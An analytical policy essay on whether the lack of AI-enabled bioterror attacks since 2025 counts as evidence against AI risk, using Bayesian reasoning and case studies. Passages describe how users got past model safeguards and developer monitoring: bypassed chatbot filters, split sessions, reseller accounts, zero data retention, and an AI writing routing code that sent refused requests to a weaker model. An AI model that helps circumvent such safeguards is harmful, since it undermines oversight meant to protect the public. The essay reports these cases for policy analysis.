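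GovAI's rates show how much more an epidemic would change a probability than its absence would. Someone who thinks annual rates of 1.05% and 0.15% are equally likely should put the chance of an epidemic of this kind within two years at 1.2%. If it happened, their confidence in the higher rate would rise from 50% to 87%. If it didn't, their confidence would fall to 49.55%. The 37-point rise, with a 1.2% chance, exactly balances the 0.45-point fall, with a 98.8% chance. So if an attack would be evidence for the tests, its absence must be evidence against them, though very weak evidence.

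The argument from ignorance infers that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The same is true of the sceptical argument about AI, whose strength depends on how likely an attack was if the tests were right.

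Historians have long argued over this question because they often infer from a writer's silence that an event didn't happen. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) describes how the philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks this inference into three probabilities: that the writer would have noticed the event if it had happened, that the writer would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived. Multiplying them gives the approximate chance that we would have heard about a real event.

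The product of these probabilities shrinks quickly. If each question gets 90%, silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If each gets 67%, silence raises it to less than 60%, although 67% sounds fairly high on its own.

Milstead applies the method to an argument by Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels argued that the bishop Papias can't have known the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never says that Papias mentioned them. Because this evidence of silence is second-hand, the calculation uses six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each is 95%, the probability that Papias didn't know the Gospels rises from 50% to about 79%, but if each is 60%, it rises only to about 51%, and the argument has almost no force.

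The public would also learn of an AI-enabled attack at second hand, through investigators and companies. But the argument from silence about AI is weak even if every attack is reported, because in GovAI's AI scenario the chance of an epidemic in two years is only about 2%. By comparison, the historian with three probabilities of 90% has a 73% chance of hearing about the event. Better detection can't make up for this difference, because there would probably have been no epidemic to detect.

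The philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, raised a deeper difficulty in 1966. If an event is the only one of its type, there is no objective way to say how probable a report of it would have been. The problem is worse for an engineered epidemic, since there hasn't been even one. Milstead's answer is to try the highest and lowest probabilities that a reasonable person could grant and see whether the conclusion changes. For the absence of reported AI-enabled attacks, that works fairly well at the extremes. Under any reasonable choice, two years without a report make a rate of several attacks a year untenable but can't settle whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%. For rates in between, such as one attack every few years, the conclusion depends on whose probabilities one uses.

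The second slogan is wrong when an absence of attacks is equally likely under both claims. If nobody was trying to start an epidemic, for example, the likelihood ratio between a sound virology exam and a bad one is exactly 1, so the absence of attacks is no evidence about the exam.

Attacks that kill everyone are another such case. Nobody would be left to count one, so people who look back will always find that none has happened, whatever the rate. This problem applies only to extinction. The average epidemic in GovAI's model kills 2.5 million people, which would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive to count it.

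The absence of attacks can raise confidence in a claim of danger if that claim made the absence more likely than rival claims did. In the table, the probability of the claim of 1.05% a year rises from 20% to 33%, because three of its four rivals implied more attacks. Someone who was unsure whether to expect GovAI's scenario or a wave of chatbot-made plagues should now be more confident in GovAI's scenario.

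By the same test, a long period without attacks is not evidence that capable attackers exist. Such attackers might hide and take their time, but the absence of attacks is at least as likely if there are none. It can only be evidence that any capable attackers who do exist are patient.

A count of zero also leaves out relevant evidence. The public record since early 2025 includes Boko Haram's AI teams and the biology projects that Anthropic found, and good reasoning uses the most detailed description available. The details can support a different conclusion from the count alone. For example, the count would be zero whether people had repeatedly tried and failed to use a virus or had no interest in viruses at all.

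### Weak evidence and large losses

Evidence that barely changes a probability barely changes the expected harm either, however large the harm is. GovAI puts expected deaths from these epidemics at 2,000 a year without AI's help and 14,000 in its AI scenario. Someone who gives the two equal weight expects 8,000 deaths a year, and after two years without such an epidemic still expects 7,946.

GovAI values the additional 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, which it says would meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. At even odds, avoiding that entire loss is worth $50 billion a year. Two years without an attack reduce that figure by less than $500 million, which almost certainly doesn't change whether a precaution is worth its price.

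Anyone whose large estimate of expected losses relied on attacks happening every year should still have cut it a great deal, as the falling average in the table shows. The calculation also takes GovAI's figures as given. Those figures rest on judgement, and doubting that judgement is a stronger objection than citing the lack of attacks so far.

In 2024, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, to oppose the AI safety bill SB 1047, objecting that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

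*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both and argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Some harms are harder to measure than others, companies choose what to disclose, and there is no data on a kind of disaster that has never happened. The paper also describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

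Casper and colleagues' example of a misleading clean record is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. By the formula for a count of zero, nine successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of failure as high as 28% per launch. Better evidence tends to come from sources like the safety warnings that engineers had. Those warnings should have outweighed the nine successes, but according to Casper and colleagues, the successes helped people to neglect them.

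The parallel with AI is imperfect because the warnings about AI come mostly from hazard proxies. A sceptic could cite Casper and colleagues, who themselves say that benchmarks are often poor stand-ins for real-world effects. They cite a review that found many tests of harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability.

They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers go about it. They think thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to speed up process regulation, because registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection would supply the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and consider the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible next to the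 risks. That may understate the burden on a small developer, but the general point about cost seems right.

Those who want stronger evidence first have a reasonable reply. The investor Martin Casado, quoted by Casper and colleagues, argued in 2024 that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to the dangers of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. They say that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful when there is no past data to calibrate the predictions.

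If that holds for bioterrorism too, the estimate of 8,000 deaths a year is the product of two invented numbers, and the fact that new evidence barely changes it is no reason to trust it. Expected-loss arguments of this kind could justify restricting almost anything that someone can imagine causing a big enough disaster.

In 2024, a group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took a more moderate position, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues complain that the article didn't disclose five of the researchers' ties to companies. A later update acknowledged in general terms that some affiliations were unlisted. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

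By the following year the two camps had moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) says that policy should help to generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up the gathering of evidence. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers can help scientists to reach a consensus, including about what remains uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report to describe the problem that early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible.

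Some laws already require companies to manage a risk before it has harmed anyone. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about restrictions with serious drawbacks, such as refusing biologists' questions or not releasing models for anyone to download. For these, Casado's demand to know the marginal risk is fair, and trials with novices have made it easier to meet than it was in 2024. The members of Congress who pointed to the lack of casualties were using a different and much worse test, because even in GovAI's AI scenario, where the danger has already risen sevenfold, the average wait for the first epidemic is about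 95 years.

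## Could delay or safeguards explain the silence?

The calculations for a count of zero cover the 20 months from spring 2025, when a model first outscored most virologists. But an attacker who began that spring might still be at work, or might have given up after a chatbot refused to help. In either case, the tests could measure the danger correctly even though no attack has happened. Both explanations are reasonable, but people could use either to excuse almost any failed forecast, so we need to check them against evidence other than the absence of attacks.

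### From capability to attack

Once a model has a dangerous capability, attackers still have to get access to it, learn to use it and prepare the attack. For virology, access came almost immediately because o3 was a public product. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

It is less clear how long attackers take to learn a new technology. Anthropic points out that terrorist groups rapidly took up encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media, and expects the same with AI. CSIS describes most terrorist groups as conservative about their methods. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the group to the police, and existing methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

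These views are compatible, because Anthropic's examples are tools for communication and money, while CSIS is mostly discussing weapons. People can use a messaging app or a chatbot the day they get it. Boko Haram's factions were getting training in how to use chatbots as early as 2023. A new weapon takes much longer, because someone has to build it and test it without being killed. If delay explains the silence, most of the delay probably comes from preparing the attack rather than learning to use the model.

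### How long earlier technologies took

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of the lag. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, traces modern terrorism partly to the invention of dynamite in 1867. The table compares dynamite with two recent technologies that anyone could buy or download.

| Technology | Available from | Early use by attackers | Lag |
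|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | February 1880: revolutionaries bomb the Winter Palace in St Petersburg | About 13 years |
| Consumer drones, for filming | January 2013: DJI's Phantom goes on sale | August 2014: Islamic State films a Syrian military base from the air | 19 months |
| Consumer drones, as weapons | January 2013 | October 2016: an Islamic State drone carrying explosives kills two Kurdish fighters in Iraq | 45 months |
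| 3D-printed guns | May 2013: an American group publishes plans for a printable pistol | October 2019: a gunman in Halle, Germany, kills two people using home-made guns, some with printed parts | Almost six and a half years |

Islamic State was flying drones with cameras more than two years before it was killing people with consumer drones, although it held territory, had workshops and was fighting a war throughout. 3D-printed guns took even longer to be used in an attack, and in Halle the printed parts played only a small role. A clearer case may be the shooting of a health insurance executive in New York in December 2024, more than 11 years after the first plans for a 3D-printed gun appeared. Police said the pistol they recovered from their suspect was at least partly 3D-printed.

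These lags reflect how much attackers wanted a weapon as well as how long it took to prepare, so they can't be used as estimates of preparation time. For example, an American who can buy a gun in a shop has little reason to print one. The table also leaves out technologies that attackers never adopted, because they have no lag to measure, and this makes adoption look more certain than it is.

Biological weapons probably take longer to prepare than drones. Aum Shinrikyo worked on them for years without success. An insider with a laboratory and years of practice could be much faster. A preparation time of six months to several years seems plausible, and AI might shorten it.

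### Correcting the exposure time

*Exposure time* is the period in which an attack using a capability could have occurred. It is the time since the capability appeared, minus the time attackers need to get access, learn and prepare. If the result is negative, there has been no exposure time.

The next table assumes that people have been starting eventually successful projects at a steady rate since spring 2025, and that access and learning take no time. It shows how strongly the absence of attacks up to December 2026 counts against a rate of one or three such projects a year. The last column gives the date by which the chance of still having seen no attack would fall to 5% if the rate were one a year, which takes three full years of exposure.

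| Preparation time | Exposure so far | Chance of silence at one a year | Chance of silence at three a year | Silence would refute one a year by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 19% | 0.7% | Spring 2028 |
| Six months | 14 months | 31% | 3% | Autumn 2028 |
| One year | 8 months | 51% | 14% | Spring 2029 |
| 18 months | 2 months | 85% | 61% | Autumn 2029 |
| Three years | None | 100% | 100% | Spring 2031 |

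How strongly the silence counts against frequent attacks depends heavily on how long attacks take to prepare. If they take no time, 20 months without an attack nearly rule out a rate of three a year. If each takes a year, that rate is doubtful but still possible, and if each takes three years, the silence is no evidence against it. People who stopped expecting frequent attacks because none occurred in the last two years may have done so too early.

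Some attackers will be quicker than others, though. If preparation takes anywhere from six months to three years, with every length equally likely, the average is 21 months. That is longer than the time since spring 2025, but the quickest attackers would already have finished. The exposure so far is equivalent to about 3.3 months in which every project could have finished, and at one project a year, the chance of silence is 76%. A preparation time of three years therefore reduces the exposure to zero only if no attacker can prepare faster.

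For claims about rare attacks, such as GovAI's AI scenario, the correction hardly matters, because they made silence very likely even without any delay.

### When delay becomes an excuse

Someone who attributes the absence of attacks to delay makes a testable prediction if they state when the capability arrived, how long preparation takes and how many attackers are at work. Together, these give a date by which a continued absence of attacks would count against the explanation. For example, someone who thinks that one capable attacker has started work each year since spring 2025, and that each needs a year to prepare, should be willing to give up that view if there has been no attack by spring 2029.

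Public warnings rarely include such a date. In November 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan said that if Congress does not act, it is "a question of when—not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack, according to 1490 WMRN's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026). Like Amodei's "sooner or later", the phrase sets no date. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, is more careful and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. But unless a prediction about how an attack will happen also includes a date, it can't be tested until an attack occurs, so the absence of attacks can't count against it.

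The start of the delay is harder to settle than its length, because new models keep appearing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions it refused. One could reasonably argue that o3 was never good enough to help an attacker, and that the delay should be counted from the models of 2026. The Active Site trial gives this argument some support, since models from mid-2025 didn't raise the share of novices who finished its core tasks.

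But moving the start date means dropping the earlier risk claim. If we count the delay from 2026, then the scores of spring 2025 did not yet signal the immediate danger that people inferred from them, and the sceptics were right about those scores. Delay becomes an excuse when people move the start date forward with each new model without withdrawing the old claim.

Long delays are similarly hard to reconcile with large gains from AI. The main worry is that AI will turn years of work into months. GovAI's first threshold, for example, is about what science graduates can achieve within three months. Anyone who believes that models have passed that threshold can't also expect every attacker to need three years. The more AI helps, the sooner attacks should come, so delay is least plausible as an explanation if the most alarming claims are true.

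A long delay should also produce some signs of preparation. If several groups had been working on biological weapons since 2025, police would probably have caught one of them through its purchases or a tip from someone its members talked to. Lone attackers would leave fainter signs, and someone in the first months of a project may have done nothing that looks unusual.

### What developers put in place

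The other explanation is that AI could help attackers, but developers have stopped it from doing so. The main biological safeguards began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with *classifiers*, automatic filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous material. As of September 2025, Anthropic applied them only to the Claude Opus 4 family. Its staff also monitored all its models for misuse and decided when to act.

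Classifiers are limited because a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to hurt people can ask the same question. Anthropic designed its early filters mainly to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons, and they let through most of the venom and toxin research in its five published cases. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably detect intent in highly technical work, so it favours vetting users. OpenAI has taken a similar approach by offering its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected partners, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026).

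Developers also train models to refuse requests themselves. This second layer matters if an attacker gets past the filters, but it can fail unnoticed. In October 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on requests to help evade the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused every request throughout, so ordinary users would not have noticed the lapse.

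Other developers have been less strict. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen experts wrote 398 dangerous questions that a publicly available model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from below 10% to nearly 100%, and many of the permissive models were old or small. Refusing more doesn't have to make a model useless to biologists, since every model answered at least 75% of the harmless questions.

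Safeguards also change without notice to users. In the three months it took to finish the study, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, those by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell, and those by Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. The test doesn't yet measure how well safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them, so the refusal rates probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

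Safeguards can explain the absence of attacks only if they worked on every model an attacker might try, because one model that helps is enough. They would also have to have worked in 2025, when most participants in the study of novices and computer-based biology reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The gaps are not limited to biology. In a November 2026 test, the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of leading chatbots, 1490 WMRN reports.

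### What successful prevention would look like

The absence of attacks could mean that safeguards work or that there was never a threat. Suppose that there would be one attack a year on average without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent nine out of ten. The chance of no attack over 20 months would then be about 85%, compared with 100% if nobody wanted to attack in the first place. The likelihood ratio is 0.85, so the absence of attacks does very little to distinguish the two explanations.

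The same problem arose with the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers spent years repairing systems, very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Some of the most useful evidence came from countries that did much less and also had little trouble. A before-and-after comparison doesn't help with AI, because Anthropic introduced its filters within weeks of o3's result, so there was never a long period with capable models and no biological safeguards.

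If safeguards are holding attackers back, though, there should be evidence that would not exist if nobody were trying. Companies should have records of attackers being refused by protected models, and some of those attackers should then have moved to models with weaker protection.

Companies have records of blocked biology requests, but the requests they have described don't come from would-be bioterrorists. Anthropic selected the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it had found, and the biology cases all involved working scientists. If the filters had stopped a novice from making a weapon, that case would surely have been notable, though Anthropic might keep it out of a public report if the police were still investigating. Anthropic says it would report to the authorities anyone who openly stated malicious intent, but gives no figure for how often it has done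 so.

The record also omits people whom safeguards deterred. Someone who expects a chatbot company to call the police may never ask a chatbot for help, and so leaves no blocked request. The absence of blocked attackers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it seems unlikely that everyone with such plans would be so careful, because people planning bombings and shootings have typed their questions into ordinary chatbots.

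The evidence that misuse moves elsewhere is stronger. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the platform's developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They later added a test to make sure such requests never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developers had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The bird flu researcher had also ended up using weaker models.

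People building conventional weapons behaved in much the same way. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all requests from a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to develop software for guided rockets. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude. A Chinese military researcher working on software to suppress air defences used Claude and also ran a separate model on an internal network.

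Safeguards do get in people's way, and those people do look for alternatives, which is good evidence that the mechanism behind this explanation exists. But the people affected are scientists and weapons engineers with their own projects, and these cases show no sign of the many frustrated novices that the explanation requires. If there had been many, I would expect at least a few to appear in a report broad enough to include a network of fake dating apps.

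### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Its developer can't watch how people use it, update its filters or cut anybody off. According to Zhang, users with enough skill can also remove the caution the developer trained into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that websites can stop hosting a model, which hinders casual users, but that nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

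Open models can help test whether safeguards explain the absence of attacks, much as countries that did little about the year 2000 bug helped test whether preparation elsewhere had prevented failures. If safeguards on closed models are all that prevents attacks, attacks should follow once equally capable open models are available. If none follow after a reasonable delay, the silence must have another cause, such as a lack of people who want to attack.

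Open models have weaker safeguards. None of those that SecureBio tested refused even half of the dangerous biology questions. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that in Tech Against Terrorism's test of almost 2,500 requests, open models without their safety controls complied with nearly everything. Many models are also available. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on one website, Hugging Face, in May 2026, though most would be of little use to an attacker.

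Whether open models are capable enough is harder to establish, but in biology they had nearly caught up with closed models by the summer of 2025. That August, OpenAI compared its open model, gpt-oss-120b, with its best closed one on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risk. Zhang reports that the open model was only 1.2 percentage points behind and that leading Chinese open models did about as well. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

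Closed models have improved a lot since then, and the recent comparisons mostly cover other skills. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, but warns that the estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from a gap of six to ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the gap is less than a year.

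In August 2026, the benchmarking company Vals AI published a general comparison of models on biology. The two best closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, each had 56 incorrect attempts. The open model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 74, slightly better than the 78 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals counted as incorrect, so these figures may understate the closed models' knowledge of biology, but an attacker can't use an answer that a model refuses to give.

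These results suggest that open models are between four months and a year behind the best closed models in biology, and probably nearer to four months. This is a loose estimate, because the most precise figures are for general ability and hacking rather than biology. But the capability that caused alarm in spring 2025 is now 20 months old, so even with a lag of a full year, open models would have reached it by spring 2026. OpenAI's own comparison suggests they reached it by August 2025.

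That leaves at most 16 months in which anyone could have used an open model as good as o3 was. If preparation takes a year, only projects started in the first four of those months could have led to an attack by now. Even if one attacker a year had been starting a project that would succeed, the chance of no attack yet would be 72%. The absence of attacks so far is therefore only slight evidence against the view that safeguards are holding attackers back.

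It is also only a partial experiment, because open and closed models differ in more than their safeguards. The strongest open models are hard to run. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. That is far too large for a home computer, and renting the hardware costs money and leaves records. The UK and US government institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's release date as 16 July 2026, with the downloadable version expected by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since released that version. The older gpt-oss-120b is less than a twentieth of the size and much easier to run, but also less capable.

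Attackers who are refused by one chatbot may not bother to switch to another model. Most people use whichever chatbot they already know, and somebody who gives up after one refusal might never learn that an open model would have answered. Safeguards on the popular chatbots could work well against such people for years, but they would do much less against an organised group that already has people assigned to getting answers out of AI.

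Companies could narrow the gap further through *distillation*, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and it did not inherit the stronger model's safeguards. The finding is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost everything, though Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain about being copied.

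Safeguards on closed models can only delay attackers who are willing to switch to open ones. If open models are four months behind, perfect safeguards on every closed model would delay an attack by about four months, and if they are a year behind, by about a year. For these attackers, the safeguards explanation is a claim about delay, so it too should come with a date. Counting from August 2025 and allowing a year for preparation and three years of exposure, an absence of attacks until August 2029 would be strong evidence that closed-model safeguards had not been preventing one attack a year.

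## Would we know if AI had helped?

The formula for a count of zero assumes that the public hears of every attack, but the count can miss cases in four ways. An attack can go unnoticed. People can notice the harm but mistake it for an accident or a natural outbreak. They can recognise an attack without learning that AI contributed to it. An attempt that failed, or that police stopped, may never become public.

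A large attack is hard to miss, because hundreds of people with the same symptoms fill hospital wards and doctors start looking for a cause within days. But doctors can easily get the cause wrong, and AI's role is even easier to overlook, because using a chatbot leaves no evidence at the scene.

Failed attempts often leave no victims, and the only witnesses have strong reasons to keep quiet. When Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Kameido in 1993, neighbours complained of a foul smell and officials took a sample of liquid from outside the cult's building, but nobody recognised the attack. It came to light only after the Tokyo subway attack of 1995, when arrested members described what they had been trying to do. A failure can also kill the person responsible. "Trial and error can kill you," a former fighter told Antonia Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted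 artificial intelligence* (2026). If someone working alone dies that way, officials may well record the death as an accident.

### The poisoning in The Dalles

The only biological attack between 1970 and 2019 known to have killed or injured at least 100 people passed as a natural outbreak for about a year. The attackers belonged to a commune that followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh had built in Wasco County, Oregon, in the early 1980s. In 1984 the commune wanted two of the three seats on the county's governing body but didn't have enough voters, so it brought in homeless people from other cities to register. A group around Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, also planned to make other voters too ill to go to the polls.

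That September and October, 751 people in The Dalles, a town of about 10,000, got salmonella poisoning. Forty-five went to hospital, and nobody died. The group had contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants as a trial run for election day. It then abandoned the plan, and its candidates did not win.

Health officials noticed the outbreak within days. State and federal investigators interviewed hundreds of people and traced most of the cases to the salad bars, but found no food or supplier that the restaurants had in common. Many restaurant workers were ill too, so the investigators concluded that food handlers with poor hygiene had probably spread the bacteria. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and sabotage of this kind had almost no precedent in the United States. Some residents suspected the commune from the start. In February 1985 an Oregon congressman, James Weaver, accused it in a speech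 to the House of Representatives, but this didn't change the official explanation.

Investigators solved the case because the conspirators fell out with their leader. Sheela and several others left for Europe in September 1985, and Rajneesh held a press conference accusing them of the poisoning and other crimes. Police searched the commune's laboratory a few weeks later and found a salmonella culture that matched the outbreak strain. Sheela pleaded guilty in 1986. The health investigators didn't publish their full account until 1997, partly because they feared giving others the idea.

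Laboratories now routinely sequence the bacteria from such outbreaks, so they would connect the patients to one another much faster. But a genetic sequence can't show intent. Scientists have had the genome of the Covid-19 virus since January 2020 and still dispute whether it came from a laboratory. The problem is worst for diseases that already circulate, because a deliberate release would look much like an ordinary outbreak. Anthropic makes this point about chikungunya, the virus in one of its case studies.

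The year's delay might have been much longer if nobody in the commune had talked. A person who used AI instead of accomplices would have fewer people who might fall out with them and talk.

Even when an attack is clearly deliberate, finding the attacker can take a long time. After Aum's sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, laboratories identified the nerve agent within about a week, but the police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called an ambulance for his wife, and newspapers treated him as the culprit. He was cleared only after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later. The FBI took almost seven years to name a culprit for the anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators can't read an attacker's chat history until they know who the attacker is, so any part AI played is usually one of the last things they learn.

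### Who sees the misuse of AI

A developer can see what people type into its service, often long before an attack. Anthropic knows that the rocket builders in northern Yemen carried out a test firing, and that it apparently failed, because they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators had to learn about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

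But developers can't see everything people do, even with their own models. Some customers have *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store their conversations and so can't search them later. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. The blocked request that exposed the project would normally have gone through the platform, so the discovery may have depended on somebody's mistake.

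It is also hard to tell from an account who is using it. The application for research on orthopoxviruses came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The Russian drone developers used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The Yemeni group split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the project's purpose. Anthropic found these cases, but it can't know how often such tricks work.

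Developers can't see how people use their open-weight models, and users of online chatbots can conceal some evidence too. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the foreign operatives who trained Boko Haram's members used laptops with encryption software and a VPN, which disguises a user's location. The VPN removes a clue that the user is in a jihadist camp, though the chatbot's developer can still see the conversation. The encryption mainly hinders soldiers or police who capture the laptop.

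Police usually start with a suspect and a seized phone or computer, so they learn about AI use only in plots they have already found, and only if the chat history survives or a company hands it over. They also decide what to tell the public. ICCT notes that in the Montreal case, police were still withholding the details two months after the arrest.

Intelligence agencies may know of other plots that never reach a court, and they can have good reasons to keep them secret, such as protecting an informant or not giving anybody ideas. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold critical information, and that nobody has a way to combine it safely. She proposes a centre where officials with security clearance and company representatives could share what they know and run classified tests of models. Without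 such a centre, even a government can't be sure that it has all the relevant information.

Researchers outside government have had to rely mostly on what militants leave online. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* explains that experts used to study traces in forums and Telegram groups, and that until recently they thought militants used AI largely for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. Their method made that conclusion likely, because militants publish their propaganda but not their questions about broken weapons. Juelich found the operational uses by talking to former members, after almost ten years of work on the group.

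Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates Boko Haram's use of AI tools to 2023, and Juelich's study came out on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International. That is a delay of two and a half to three and a half years, for two organisations that had training sessions, dedicated teams and former members willing to talk. If a similar group had started using AI for biological weapons in spring 2025, a study on the same timetable would appear between late 2027 and late 2028. Police would presumably look harder for a biological weapon than for improvements in raids, so the wait might be shorter.

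### A biased sample

The people who get caught are not typical of the people who try. Anthropic points out that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones can get help through requests that look like ordinary science. In a large secret programme such as Biopreparat, even the scientists may not know what their work is for.

The known plots are therefore weak evidence of how skilled the undetected ones are. If every would-be poisoner in the news was inept and told a chatbot exactly what they wanted, that may only be because inept plotters are easy to find.

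Because of this bias, the lack of known cases is better evidence about novices who use the big commercial chatbots than about experts, states or anyone with a private model. A beginner who needs help with every step has to describe the project to a chatbot repeatedly, perhaps for months, whereas a virologist might need answers to a few questions that any colleague could have asked. The evidence about novices is important because Dario Amodei's main fear is of people with murderous intent but no training.

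### Putting detection into the formula

Suppose that attacks happen r times a year and that each has a chance d of becoming known, independently of the others. Known attacks then happen at a rate of d × r a year, and the chance of hearing of none in T years is e^(−drT). For two claims with rates r1 and r0, the likelihood ratio becomes

e^(−d(r1−r0)T)

When d is 1, this is the earlier formula. When d is 0, the ratio is 1 and silence is no evidence at all.

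Nobody has measured d, so any value is a judgement. For large attacks, 0.9 seems reasonable. For example, a 95% chance that people notice the harm and a 95% chance that they then recognise it as deliberate give a d of about 0.9. If they must also discover that AI was involved, and do so only half the time, d falls to 0.45. For failed attempts, a rough guess is 0.2, because few people see a failure and many of them want to keep it secret.

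The table compares a claim that AI adds one event a year with a claim that it adds none. Each claim starts at 50% probability, and two years pass without a known event. The last column gives the rule of three corrected for detection, 3/(dT).

| What must become known | d | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in one a year | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with certainty | 1 | 0.14 | 12% | 1.5 |
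| A large attack | 0.9 | 0.17 | 14% | 1.7 |
| A large attack and AI's part in it | 0.45 | 0.41 | 29% | 3.3 |
| A failed attempt | 0.2 | 0.67 | 40% | 7.5 |

Correcting for undetected cases makes little difference for large attacks but a great difference for failed attempts. If one in ten large attacks is missed, the final confidence that AI causes one every year rises only from 12% to 14%, so the claim remains unlikely. If only one in five failed attempts is detected (d = 0.2), ten years without a recorded attempt provide no more evidence than two years would with perfect records. A sceptic who says that there haven't been any failed attempts is relying on a record that probably misses most of them.

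Whether people would discover AI's role matters less for engineered epidemics than the third row suggests. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic on purpose since spring 2025, with or without AI, so there is no known attack in which AI's role could have been missed. The appropriate detection probability for these epidemics is therefore 0.9. With the rates from GovAI's model, 1.05% and 0.15% a year, two years without a known attack lower a confidence of 50% in the higher rate to 49.60%, compared with 49.55% under perfect detection. The difference is small because two years without an attack would be weak evidence even if detection were perfect.

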